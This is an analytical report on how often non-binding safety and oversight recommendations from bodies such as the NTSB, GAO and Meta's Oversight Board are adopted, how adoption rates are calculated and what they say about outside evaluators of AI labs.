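# How often non-binding safety and oversight recommendations are adopted, and what this implies for AI labs

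## Advisory bodies and what non-binding means

A non-binding recommendation is a formal request for a specific change, sent to an agency, company or other body (the recipient) that has no legal or contractual duty to carry it out. Much public oversight relies on such requests. Accident investigators can ask an aviation regulator to change a rule, but they cannot change it themselves. Government auditors can tell a department what is wrong with a programme and how to fix it, but they cannot make the department act. The outside reviewers who test AI companies' models cannot compel changes either, and they have a much shorter track record.

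Recipients of a non-binding recommendation are free to refuse it, but some must reply by a deadline and give reasons if they refuse. A recommendation is accepted when the recipient says it agrees, even if it has not yet changed anything. It is implemented only once the recipient has made the recommended change or an equivalent one. It is closed when nobody is tracking it any longer, whether because the recipient did the work, because it refused, or because events made the request pointless.

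### The bodies that give the advice

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, along with significant rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. The President nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. Congress funds the agency. The board addresses its recommendations to whoever can best fix the problem. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists the Department of Transportation, the Coast Guard, state agencies, manufacturers, operators and labour unions among the possible recipients. The Congressional Research Service notes in *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* that the board has no authority to make any of them comply.

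The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, evaluates government programmes, often at the request of a congressional committee, and sends recommendations mainly to the heads of the agencies that run them. The President appoints its head, the Comptroller General, with the Senate's consent, for a single fifteen-year term, and Congress funds the office. Federal law requires agencies to give the Comptroller General the information he or she requires about their activities and finances. If an agency withholds a record, its head has 20 days to answer a written request for it. These powers do not let GAO change how an agency runs a programme.

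Inspectors general do similar work from the inside. Each large federal department has one, whose staff audit and investigate only that department, with money from Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 4*, the President appoints inspectors general with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, but each reports to the head of the agency being examined and works under that person's general supervision. The law partly offsets this by requiring inspectors general to send any document recommending corrective action to the relevant congressional committees as well as to the agency head.

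An ombudsman investigates complaints from members of the public about how an authority has treated them, and advises that authority. The European Parliament elects the European Ombudsman, who investigates the institutions of the European Union, and the EU budget funds the office. In 2025 the office handled 3,490 new complaints and opened 492 inquiries, about a third of them on transparency, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Britain has several ombudsmen, including the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates government departments and the National Health Service in England.

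Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post, and the Board began taking cases in 2020. Meta funds the Board through a trust. It also chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it pick the first members. The Board makes its recommendations only to Meta.

Outside evaluators of AI labs are the newest of these bodies and the most varied. They include METR, a non-profit that tests how far AI models can act on their own, and the AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, test safeguards, and sometimes comment on a lab's own safety analysis. The lab generally decides which evaluators get access, to which model and for how long, whereas a president appoints an inspector general. The lab and the evaluator agree on what the evaluator may publish. Taxpayers fund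 the AI Security Institute, donations largely fund METR, and commercial testers charge the lab. Evaluators give their advice to the lab, and the public may not see it.

### Decisions, findings, recommendations and orders

Press reports often describe these bodies as "ruling" or "ordering", which hides differences in how binding their conclusions are, sometimes within a single document. Meta has committed to comply when the Oversight Board decides that a particular post should come down or go back up. It has made no such commitment when the same ruling recommends changing the policy behind the post. According to Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, recommendations are not binding on the company. A user can therefore win a case without Meta changing the policy.

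A finding is a conclusion about what happened or why, so it can't be implemented the way a recommendation can. In January 2026 the NTSB finished its investigation of the collision between an Army helicopter and a regional jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, which had killed 67 people a year earlier. In *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, Homendy (2026) counted 75 findings and 50 recommendations in the final report, and complained that six months later many of the safety gaps remained. A recipient could agree with all the findings without carrying out any of the recommendations. Homendy appealed to Congress, which, unlike the NTSB, can write the changes into law.

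Ombudsmen judge conduct as well as facts. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the European Commission had prepared several urgent legislative proposals without following parts of its own rulebook. She recommended that the Commission apply the rules predictably and keep future urgent proposals transparent, evidence-based and inclusive. She also made several "suggestions", which are softer than recommendations, for the coming revision of the rulebook.

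An order comes from a body with legal power over the recipient, normally a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of the Transportation Department that regulates flying, can forbid an airline to operate an aircraft that lacks a given piece of equipment. The NTSB can only ask the FAA to do so. But the NTSB also decides appeals against FAA enforcement actions, and those decisions are binding, so whether a statement binds anyone depends on which power the body was using when it made it.

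### One recommendation from issue to closure

In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. Four airliners were standing on the taxiway, and the Airbus came down to about 100 feet before its crew climbed away. Investigators wanted to hear what the pilots had said to each other, but the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and had recorded over the approach before Air Canada's managers learned how serious the event was.

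On 10 October 2018 the NTSB issued recommendation A-18-30, which asked the FAA to require voice recorders with a 25-hour memory on all newly built aeroplanes that must carry one. A companion recommendation, A-18-31, asked the FAA to require the same by the start of 2024 on aeroplanes already in service that must carry both a voice recorder and a flight data recorder.

A new recommendation begins life as "Open—Await Response". Once the recipient has answered, NTSB staff assess the answer and the board members approve one of the classifications in the NTSB's *Status Explanation*. "Acceptable", while a recommendation is still open, means that the recipient has a plan that would satisfy it when complete. "Unacceptable" can mean that the recipient disagrees, or merely that it is slow. In May 2023 the FAA wrote that it had started work on a rule for new aircraft. That November, as the NTSB recounts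 in its report on a runway incident at New York's Kennedy airport, the board classed A-18-30 as open and acceptable. It classed A-18-31 as open and unacceptable, out of concern that the rule would leave out the existing fleet. (The labels are not perfectly reliable: in a comment letter less than three months later, the NTSB (2024) still listed A-18-30 as unacceptable.)

The FAA had accepted the main request, but no aeroplane had a new recorder as a result. The work went through federal rulemaking, with a proposal published in December 2023, public comments, and revised cost estimates. The two agencies disagreed about retrofitting existing aircraft. The FAA counted 29,561 of them and thought the cost excessive, while the NTSB put the number at about 13,500 and argued that operators could swap the units during routine maintenance. By the NTSB's count, lost cockpit audio hampered at least 18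 more investigations between October 2018 and April 2024, including one into the Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 that suddenly lost cabin pressure in January 2024.

In May 2024 Congress then passed an act requiring 25-hour recorders on airliners built more than a year after that date, and on existing ones within six years. The FAA issued its final rule for new aircraft on 2 February 2026, a little over seven years after the recommendation, which made the request binding on the operators the rule covers.

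It is hard to say how much of this the NTSB caused. The FAA proposed its rule before Congress acted, which is some evidence that the recommendation had an effect. But the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) records that the International Civil Aviation Organization had adopted a 25-hour standard for large new commercial aircraft in 2016, two years before the NTSB made its recommendation. And the statute setting the deadline for airliners was already in force when the FAA issued the rule, so the FAA had no discretion over that deadline.

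The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* now lists A-18-30 among the recommendations that the board has closed after successful implementation. The retrofit request remains open as A-24-9, which the board issued to replace A-18-31.

A published rule is itself evidence that a recommendation was adopted, but private recipients have to provide evidence that they acted. After a seaplane crash in Washington State killed ten people in September 2022, the NTSB sent three recommendations to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, about the assembly of a part in the tail controls. The company revised its maintenance manual and sent a notice to every operator, and the NTSB closed all three recommendations on 15 April 2026. This record is good evidence that the instructions changed, but weaker evidence of what mechanics now do.

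An adoption rate also depends on who decides that a recommendation has been carried out. The NTSB judges each response against what it originally asked for. Meta judges its own progress, and its table lists a recommendation as "complete" once the company has done, in full or in part, what it promised in its reply. The Oversight Board therefore keeps a separate tally. Its *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* has a category for changes that Meta has reported without publishing evidence of them.

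### Who has to answer, and by when

Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code sets the strictest duty to reply in this group. Within 90 days of receiving an NTSB recommendation, the Secretary of Transportation must state in writing whether the department intends to adopt it in full, in part, or not at all. The response must include a timetable for whatever the department intends to adopt and reasons for whatever it refuses. The NTSB must publish both the recommendation and the response in a free online database. The Secretary must also report to Congress each year on the airline recommendations that the department has yet to finish or has refused in the past year.

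These requirements bind the Secretary but not other recipients, such as aircraft manufacturers, unions or the Army. The NTSB can only request an answer from them. Its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* sets the same 90-day deadline for everyone, or 30 days if the matter is urgent. The board has a status for closing recommendations whose recipients never reply.

Section 720 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, which covers GAO, is looser about what the answer must contain. The head of an agency must submit a written statement on action "taken or planned" within 180 days of GAO's report. The section does not expressly require the agency to accept or reject each recommendation, or to give reasons for a refusal, so on its own it falls a little short of a full duty to reply. Its strength comes from requiring the agency to send the statement to GAO, the main oversight committees in both houses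 and, with its next request for money, the committees that decide its budget. Until 2019 the deadline was 60 days. The act that extended it also made agencies report on GAO and inspector general recommendations that were still open or had closed without implementation.

For inspector general recommendations, the U.S. Code covers the agency's action as well as its reply. Once an agency head has made a formal decision on a recommendation, the agency has 12 months from the date of the report to complete the action. If it misses that deadline, the inspector general must list the matter in each half-yearly report until the agency has finished.

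| Recipient | Source of the advice | What the recipient must do | Deadline | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Transportation | NTSB | Adopt, adopt in part or refuse, with timetable or reasons | 90 days from receipt | 49 U.S.C. 1135 |
| Manufacturers, operators, unions and others | NTSB | Nothing under section 1135 | 90 days requested, 30 if urgent | NTSB request only |
| Heads of federal agencies | GAO | State action taken or planned | Before the 181st day after the report | 31 U.S.C. 720 |
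| Heads of federal agencies | Inspectors general | Complete the action decided on | 12 months from the report | Federal statute |
| EU institutions | European Ombudsman | Give their views on a finding of maladministration | Three months | Article 228, Treaty on the Functioning of the EU |
| Meta | Oversight Board | Respond publicly to each recommendation | 60 days | Meta's own undertaking |
| AI labs | Outside evaluators | Nothing under US federal law | None | Contract, if it provides for a reply |

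Meta's 60-day deadline for responding to the Board is only a promise, and a response within it may leave the recommendation undecided, because one of the five answers Meta can give is "Assessing Feasibility". For example, the Board asked Meta to remove the term "transgenderism" from its policy on hateful conduct. Meta responded on 20 June 2025, and almost a year later its table still listed the request as under assessment. Anyone can look up that status. But if an AI lab receives a recommendation in a private report and its contract with the evaluator does not require an answer, the lab can leave it unanswered, and outsiders may never learn that the recommendation was made.

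## What an adoption rate measures and what it leaves out

Advisory bodies often sum up their record as one percentage. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a rate of 74% for its 317 recommendations to Meta, which includes changes still in progress and work that Meta says it already does. Other bodies leave those out, or count only the recommendations they have finished tracking. Two percentages can therefore differ a lot even when the recipients behaved the same way.

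### Four formulas

Suppose an oversight body has issued 100 recommendations to one company. The company has fully implemented 20 and partly implemented 15, and the body has checked all 35. The company says it has implemented another 15 but has produced no evidence. It is still working on 25 and has refused 25.

| Rate | Formula | Result for the invented body |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | (implemented + in progress + already done) ÷ all issued | (20 + 15 + 15 + 25) ÷ 100 = 75% |
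| Closed-case | closed as implemented or already done ÷ all closed as either adopted or not adopted | 50 ÷ 75 = 67% |
| Verified | full or partial implementation confirmed by someone other than the recipient ÷ all issued | 35 ÷ 100 = 35% |
| Cohort | issued in one year and implemented within a fixed number of years ÷ all issued in that year | Needs dates |

The broad rate counts a recommendation as soon as the recipient says it has started work, even if that work then stays unfinished for years. In January 2021 the Oversight Board asked Meta to align the rules of Instagram and Facebook and to say where they differed. Meta had still not finished almost three years later, according to *Burden of Proof* (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues), an account by the Board's staff of how they track recommendations. In the invented example, the final figure could be anywhere from 50% to 75%, depending on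 how many of the 25 unfinished items are completed.

The closed-case rate excludes open recommendations from both the numerator and the denominator. This doesn't distort the rate much if the company eventually adopts them about as often as the closed ones. But difficult recommendations probably take longest, and if so, the rate overstates adoption.

The adoption rate also depends on how soon the adviser closes a recommendation that has been refused. Under the definitions on an archived NTSB page from 2008, the board can keep a recommendation open after the recipient has disagreed, if it thinks there is enough evidence to ask again. If the invented body did this with 15 of its 25 refusals, its closed-case rate would rise from 67% to 83% (50 of 60) without the company adopting any more recommendations.

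The verified rate, by contrast, errs on the low side, because it counts every recommendation without evidence of adoption as not adopted. Some changes are also easier to verify than others. Shiffman and colleagues could most often confirm changes to what Meta publishes, such as its written rules, because anyone can read them. To confirm a change in how Meta enforces those rules, they usually needed the company's internal data. So a recipient may have a low verified rate because it discloses little about the changes it has made.

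A cohort rate is the share of recommendations issued in the same period that are finished within a set time. If the body issued all 100 recommendations in one year, the company's rate would be 10% after one year, 30% after two and 50% after four, counting the 15 it reported finishing without giving evidence. This is the fairest way to compare bodies, because every recommendation gets the same amount of time, so a body doesn't look worse for having issued a large batch last month. However, nobody can yet calculate a four-year rate for recommendations issued last year.

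SIGMA, a joint programme of the OECD and the European Union that assesses public administrations, already uses something close to a cohort rate. For recommendations that government departments' internal auditors made in a given year, SIGMA's *Follow-up and implementation of audit recommendations (%)* measures the share that the auditors followed up within one year. Assessors check the reported data against a detailed review of five organisations, and award no points if they conclude that the data are unreliable.

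### Choices inside the formulas

Even when the formula is settled, someone has to decide which category each recommendation belongs in. Meta judges its own progress. According to figures from Shiffman and colleagues, in December 2023 the Oversight Board lacked published evidence for about two in five of the recommendations that Meta described as implemented or already done. An adviser is a better judge than the recipient, but it also has an interest in the result, because a high rate makes its own work look effective.

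An adoption rate depends on how partial adoptions are counted. If the invented body gave half credit for its 15 partial cases, its verified rate would fall from 35% to 27.5%, and with no credit it would fall to 20%. It can also be hard to tell a partial adoption from a refusal. After Meta removed a post of Indigenous art as hate speech, the Board asked it to measure how accurately its reviewers applied the exceptions that protect art and posts about human rights abuses. Meta replied that it had no ready sample of such posts. Thirteen months after the recommendation, it supplied an overall accuracy figure for its hate speech enforcement. Shiffman and colleagues thought this met the spirit of the recommendation at a high level but revealed nothing about the original concern. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether to count that response as partial implementation or a polite refusal.

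A substitute action can also be as good as the one recommended. The NTSB definitions include a category for a different action that meets the recommendation's objective. The grader then has to know the objective, which is one reason the Oversight Board now states with each recommendation what it would accept as implementation.

Advisers sometimes recommend what the recipient is already doing. The NTSB classifies such recommendations as "Reconsidered", along with cases where the recipient persuaded the board that its idea would not work. The Oversight Board's 74% includes them as successes. Suppose 10 of the invented company's 15 unevidenced items were of this kind. Removing them from both the numerator and denominator of the closed-case rate lowers it from 67% to 62% (40 of 65). Counting them as failures lowers it to 53% (40 of 75). Removing them seems fairest, because the adviser was mistaken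 about the facts and the recipient neither followed nor rejected the advice.

The unit of counting can matter more than any of this. For example, a body might send nine recommendations to one regulator, which adopts three, and a tenth to ten airlines, which all adopt it. The adoption rate is 40% (4 out of 10) if each recommendation counts once, but 68% (13 out of 19) if each recipient's response to each recommendation counts separately. Merging recommendations can also change the rate. Meta, for instance, tracks similar recommendations from three different Oversight Board cases as one item. Splitting them can have a similar effect. If a recipient carries out two of the three requests in a recommendation, that is one partial success, but if the requests had been issued separately, they would count as two full successes and a refusal. The Board now tries to ask for only one change in each recommendation,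 mainly to avoid misunderstandings. The total can also depend on which recommendations are included. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) covers the 326 recommendations to which the company has responded, which may not be the number the Board has issued.

How long to wait before judging whether a recommendation was adopted depends on what the adviser recommended. The FAA took a little over seven years to require 25-hour cockpit recorders on new aircraft, so that recommendation would count as a failure if adoption were measured after five years, but as a success after ten. The NTSB page gives one year as the typical target for recommendations marked urgent. A single time limit would be too short for new regulations or too long for urgent recommendations.

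None of the four formulas accounts for how important each recommendation is. Suppose a railway receives nine recommendations to correct its manuals and one to replace a faulty brake. If it corrects the manuals but doesn't replace the brake, its adoption rate is 90%. The obvious remedy is a weighted rate, which divides the total weight of the adopted recommendations by the total weight of all of them. If the brake recommendation has 20 times the weight of each manual recommendation, the rate is 9 out of 29, or 31%.

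The adviser needs a basis for choosing a weight such as 20. Expected lives saved would be a natural weight for safety advice, but according to the NTSB page, the board does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations. An adviser who sets the weights after hearing the reply may also be tempted to rate whatever the recipient refused as minor. Weights are more credible if the adviser publishes them with the recommendations. Suntharanurak, in *RIM*, proposes that audit bodies track an impact score and the time to implementation alongside the implementation rate. A cruder option, which needs no scores, is to publish a separate rate for recommendations the adviser marked as urgent when it issued them.

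### From a high rate to real influence

People mostly care about adoption rates because they want to know whether advice works. The OECD's *Enhancing the Oversight Impact of Chile's Supreme Audit Institution* treats implementation rates as instrumental to an audit body's impact, on the grounds that audits bring about change mainly through their reports. That is reasonable, since a recommendation that nobody implements has no direct effect. But a high rate shows real influence only if the changes happened, they made a difference, and the recipient would not have made them anyway. The adviser must also have asked for what it thought necessary, not just for what it could get.

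Verifying that a change happened does not show whether it made a difference. In one early case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to stop its software from wrongly flagging posts that raise awareness of breast cancer symptoms. Meta improved the software and reported that, over 30 days in 2023, the improvements sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers that it would otherwise have removed automatically. The Board asked how many breast cancer posts Meta removed in total, but did not get an answer. The recommendation counts as implemented even though, as Shiffman and colleagues point out, nobody can tell without that total whether 2,500 posts is most of the problem or a small part of it.

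The premise that the recipient would not have acted anyway is harder to establish. Suppose two bodies issue ten recommendations each. Body A's recipient adopts nine, all of which it had already planned, while Body B's recipient adopts four, none of which would have happened otherwise. Body A has the higher adoption rate, at 90% to Body B's 40%, but it has changed nothing, while Body B has brought about four changes.

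Political scientists have worked on this problem for a long time under the heading of power. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, defined the amount of one actor's power over another as a difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that the other party does something when the actor tries to bring it about, and p₂ is the probability that it does so when the actor does nothing. M is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 for Body A and 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 for Body B. An adoption rate estimates only p₁. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. Nearly all of them would comply, but anyone who took this as a sign of power would seem mad, because the drivers would have kept right without the command.

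*Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) describes a similar division of success by the political theorist Brian Barry. He called the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the increase in that probability if you do try "decisiveness". An adoption rate is the sum of the two, and Body A's consists entirely of luck.

This is a little unfair to Body A, because planned changes are often dropped. If the next round of budget cuts would otherwise have ended three of the nine planned changes, the recommendations saved those three, and Body A had nearly as much effect as Body B. The recommendations might also have brought a change forward by several years, which would matter a good deal for a safety device but is not reflected in a count of changes made.

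It also matters why the recipient had those plans. Lukes and Haglund object to calling it luck when outcomes keep matching one group's interests, since a group can constrain others without doing anything in particular. Their main example is business owners, whose ordinary economic decisions politicians have to take into account. Similarly, a department that expects an audit may fix its accounts before the auditors arrive. The auditors then recommend changes that the department has already planned, but only because it expected an audit. The recommendation itself has no effect, but having auditors could have a large one, and that is the relevant effect when deciding whether to have an advisory body at all.

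A close match between advice and plans can also mean that the recipient influenced the adviser. Dahl describes a "chameleon" senator who always guesses how the majority will vote and then votes with it. A ranking of senators' influence based on voting records would put him at the top, although the Senate has power over him. An adviser who learns from the recipient what it is willing to do, and then recommends it, is in the same position.

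A different objection is that the counterfactual test gives too little credit when an outcome has several causes. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* uses the example of two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Both helped to cause the death, though the victim would have died even if one of them had not fired. The NTSB may likewise have helped to bring about the 25-hour recorder rule, even if the international standard and Congress would have been enough without it. This seems a fair way to assign credit, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on advice, who needs to know what would be different without it.

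### Asking only for what one expects to get

Body B could raise its adoption rate from 40% to 100% by dropping the six recommendations that the recipient refuses. The recipient would still make the same four changes, but the public would no longer learn that anyone had thought the other six necessary. Advisers have a reason to do this if funders or journalists judge them by their adoption rates. Recipients can also narrow the list in advance, as OpenAI has done by limiting what outside reviewers may ask for. An influential adviser and a timid one can therefore both have high adoption rates.

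Anticipating refusal can also improve advice. An adviser who knows the recipient's budget and systems may find a cheaper way to get most of the benefit. In the Indigenous art case, Meta balked at a study that would have required its experts to label many posts by hand. Shiffman and colleagues conclude that it helps to start data negotiations with what the company already collects. The Board also started discussing its recommendations with Meta after publishing them, and over time fewer of Meta's responses missed the point.

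Both the objection and the reply can be right, depending on how much the adviser gives up. Suppose an adviser can recommend one of three measures, and the recipient will do nothing unless asked:

| Version of the recommendation | Benefit if adopted | Chance of adoption | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full remedy | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Cheaper remedy | 60 | 70% | 42 |
| Token measure | 5 | 95% | 4.75 |

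Investigators show good judgement when they recommend the cheaper remedy instead of the full one, but recommending only the token measure gives the highest adoption rate and the least benefit. The adoption rate rises with each step, so readers can't use it to tell the two apart. They can learn more by comparing the recommendations with the findings in the same report. If the investigators identified a serious hazard and recommended only a review of the training materials, they may well have weakened their advice to suit the recipient.

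The table also leaves out the value a refused recommendation can have. A refusal on the public record can be useful to people with the power to require the change. For example, the FAA resisted fitting 25-hour recorders to existing aircraft, and Congress then required them on airliners.

### Evidence that would show influence

Evidence of this kind is scarce. *Measuring supreme audit institutions' outcomes* (Bonollo, 2019) reviewed research on the results of national audit bodies and found that the research rarely used quantitative indicators and relied more on description or even anecdote. Dahl had trouble getting such evidence even for the US Senate, where every roll-call vote is public, because nobody had systematic records of what senators did before the votes.

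Before-and-after data are the easiest kind to get. In January 2023 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta allow an Iranian protest slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei" but that protesters use to mean "down with Khamenei", and that it lift the penalties on users whose posts it had wrongly removed. Meta said it had followed the recommendations but gave no evidence. Shiffman and colleagues therefore took a set of public posts with the slogan, covering three months, that a research firm had collected in October 2022. After the decision, they searched the same three months again and found 18 posts on Instagram and 20 on Facebook that were missing from the earlier set. The increase on Instagram was statistically significant, but there was no significant difference on Facebook, where other posts had disappeared in the meantime.

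This is moderately good evidence that Meta restored some posts on Instagram. It rests on the assumption that Meta had restored any post found only in the later search, and it covers only public content. A before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out other causes, though a coincidence seems unlikely here because the recommendation was so specific. For a broad recommendation, such as improving a safety culture, the same method would provide very little evidence.

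Documents that record the recipient's earlier plans, such as dated budgets, engineering schedules, draft rules and minutes, give more direct evidence of what it would have done without the recommendation. Dahl gives the example of a company president who seems to set policy, because his officials carry out every policy he announces. It then emerges that the head of the sales department had proposed each policy to him first, and that order of events shows who was influencing whom. For an advisory body, the best evidence would be a plan the recipient had filed with a third party before seeing even a draft of the recommendation. Statements made afterwards are much weaker evidence, since a company will say it had always meant to act if it dislikes looking pushed, or thank the adviser if it wants to look responsive.

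A comparison group gives the best estimate of the effect of advice, particularly if the recipients are chosen at random. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran such an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian municipalities whose mayors were attending a convention. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked local officials whether their municipality sent such letters. Of the municipalities whose mayors weren't invited, 32% did. Attending the session raised the probability of sending letters by 10 percentage points.

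If the mayors who attended started from the same base, about 42% of them sent letters. An adviser who reported that figure as an adoption rate would be claiming four times the true effect. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the effect across everyone invited was closer to 4 percentage points. The letters were also cheap and simple, so the result is a poor guide to how recipients treat advice that is expensive to follow.

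Most of the advisers in this report cannot copy the design, because a recipient such as the FAA or Meta has no comparison group. They could still compare the problems they raised with similar ones they left alone, but advisers tend to pick the worst problems, which the recipient might have fixed first anyway. An adviser with forty minor recommendations could avoid this bias by issuing twenty at random and holding back the rest for a year, though it would be indefensible to hold back a recommendation about something like a faulty brake.

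## Accident investigators: the National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB has one of the longest records of any body that can only advise. It has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967 and, by its count, recipients have carried out 82% of those it has closed. That figure is credible, but it depends heavily on which recommendations the board chooses to close. In 2025 the rate was much lower for the FAA, which receives most of the board's aviation recommendations.

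### How the NTSB grades replies

Only a vote of the board members can close a recommendation. The table combines the definitions on an archived NTSB page with the counting rule in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

| Closing status | What happened | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds recommended action | The recipient did more than the board had in mind | Success |
| Acceptable action | The recipient did what the board asked | Success |
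| Acceptable alternate action | The recipient met the objective in another way | Success |
| Unacceptable action | The recipient refused or was too slow, and the board gave up | Failure |
| Unacceptable action, no response received | The recipient never replied | Failure |
| Reconsidered | The recipient was already complying, or convinced the board that the idea was wrong | None |
| No longer applicable | Events removed the need, or the company closed down | None |
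| Superseded | The board issued a better recommendation in its place | None |

It makes sense to leave out the last three, since nobody would want to score a bankrupt airline as having refused. "Superseded" is the awkward one. A recipient can resist a request for years, and if the board then reissues it in a new form, the old request can drop out of the rate with no verdict. (The board sometimes adds one, with labels such as "Unacceptable Action Superseded".)

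The board judges compliance fairly strictly. In 2025 it closed seven recommendations to the Coast Guard and the Transportation Department's agencies as unacceptable, and in six of those cases the recipient said it had already dealt with the matter. For example, in 2012 the NTSB asked the Coast Guard to bring its testing of civilian staff after accidents into line with federal marine rules. The Coast Guard changed its policies and asked the board to close the recommendation. The board closed it as unacceptable because the new policies did not require alcohol tests for civilians. If the agencies had judged their own compliance, their adoption rate among recommendations closed that year would have been 98% (42 of 43) instead of 84% (36 of 43).

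### The overall rate

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists rates for 1988 to 2008, ranging from 80.5% in 1988 to 82.5% in 1999. Recipients' responses probably varied more from year to year, because the figures appear to be cumulative. If each one covers every recommendation since 1967, a single bad year would hardly change it. At the time, the board also seems to have counted open recommendations as successes if it approved of the recipient's plan and as failures if it did not, so the rates partly reflect planned action and are not true closed-case rates.

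The current cumulative adoption rate in the annual report is 82% of more than 13,000 closed recommendations. It is unclear whether that total includes recommendations closed as superseded, reconsidered or no longer applicable. If it does, the rate excluding them is somewhat higher than 82%.

For 2025, the NTSB website lists 131 recommendations issued, 67 closed as acceptable and 9 closed as unacceptable, a closed-case rate of 88% (67 of 76). The annual report lists more closures, 113 acceptable and 12 unacceptable, but the rate is about the same at 90% (113 of 125). The NTSB says in both places that it counts closures by recipient, yet the annual report lists 16 urgent closures and the website lists 3. One possible explanation is that the website actually counts each recommendation once.

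Dividing the 67 closures by the 131 new recommendations would be misleading. The NTSB usually takes several years to close a recommendation, so most of the 2025 closures probably concern recommendations from earlier years. The units also differ, because the 131 become 302 if each recipient counts separately. Closures were also low in 2025, as the board closed an average of 188 recommendations a year as acceptable between 2021 and 2025.

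### The FAA and other recipients

The annual report breaks down the 2025 closures for the federal transport agencies. Subtracting them from the totals gives the figures for everyone else, including companies, unions and state agencies.

| Recipient | Closed acceptable | Closed unacceptable | Closed-case rate | Open with an unacceptable response, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
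| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| Rest of the Transportation Department | 8 | 0 | 100% | 26 |
| All other recipients | 77 | 5 | 94% | Not given |

The FAA accounts for half of the unacceptable closures in the table. But fifteen closures is a small sample, and the six refusals covered only about three subjects. Three refusals were about the rules for air tours and similar flights, two about how the FAA supervises airlines going through major organisational change, and one about wiring errors in anti-skid brakes.

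The last column matters more than the rates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, has a rate of 100%, yet it also has 62 open recommendations with an unacceptable response, more than any other agency. If the board had given up on five of those 62, the agency's rate for the year would have been 50%.

There is a similar gap between modes of transport. The board closed 17 aviation recommendations as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 68%. For railways, pipelines and hazardous materials, it closed 24 as acceptable and listed none as unacceptable.

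*Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues at the television unit InvestigateTV and Indiana University's Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism, analyzed the NTSB's aviation recommendations since 2000. Of the 1,752 recommendations, 1,396 had gone to the FAA. The board had closed nearly 25% of those 1,396 as unacceptable or replaced them with a new recommendation after a later crash.

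The 25% is better read as an upper limit on outright refusals among the closed cases, because the FAA may have adopted the replacement, or may have been working on the original when the board replaced it. The figure also leaves out open recommendations. Featherston and colleagues counted 187 of these to the FAA. About a third had an unacceptable response, and 15 had been outstanding for more than ten years.

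An older audit found a lower rate than the board's own figures. GAO's *Aviation Safety* examined significant recommendations that GAO, the NTSB and the Transportation Department's inspector general made to the FAA in the early 1990s. The FAA generally agreed with them and had implemented 64% by October 1995. The NTSB's acceptance rate for all recipients that year was 82.2%. The two rates don't conflict, because they cover different recommendations. GAO also counted only completed work, giving the FAA no credit for good plans.

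### How long adoption takes

The best data on timing date from 2010, when News21, a student reporting project, and the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, calculated how long recipients had taken to carry out NTSB recommendations. *Travel Safety Recommendations Ignored for Years* reports that the average had risen from 3.4 years to 5.4 over the previous decade. The FAA and the aviation industry were the fastest, at nearly four years, and the federal road safety agencies were the slowest, at almost eight. In individual cases, regulators took 24 years to require anti-lock brakes on trucks, and the Federal Railroad Administration took 36 to settle on a safer design for rail cars.

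These averages cover only the recommendations that recipients carried out to the board's satisfaction. They leave out the quarter that were still pending or that the board had replaced or given up on, so the typical wait for a new recommendation was probably longer. The upward trend is harder to interpret because an agency that clears a backlog of old recommendations raises the average, even though it is doing better than before. The Transportation Department said it was clearing its backlog in 2010.

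Refusals are slow too. The seven that the NTSB recorded against federal transport agencies in 2025 dated from 2012, 2019 and 2021.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

The January 2025 collision in Washington led to both a very quick response and a very slow one. An American Airlines regional jet was approaching the airport from the south that evening when the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33. An Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac on a helicopter route that passed close to that runway's approach path. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, although enough staff were on duty to split the job. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequency.

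*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes two radio failures before a helicopter and a jet collided. The helicopter crew said they could see the jet and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed. Because of degraded reception, the crew never heard the word "circling" in the controller's description of the jet's path. In the last 20 seconds before the collision, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of an instruction to pass behind the jet. The aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level, and all 67 people on board died.

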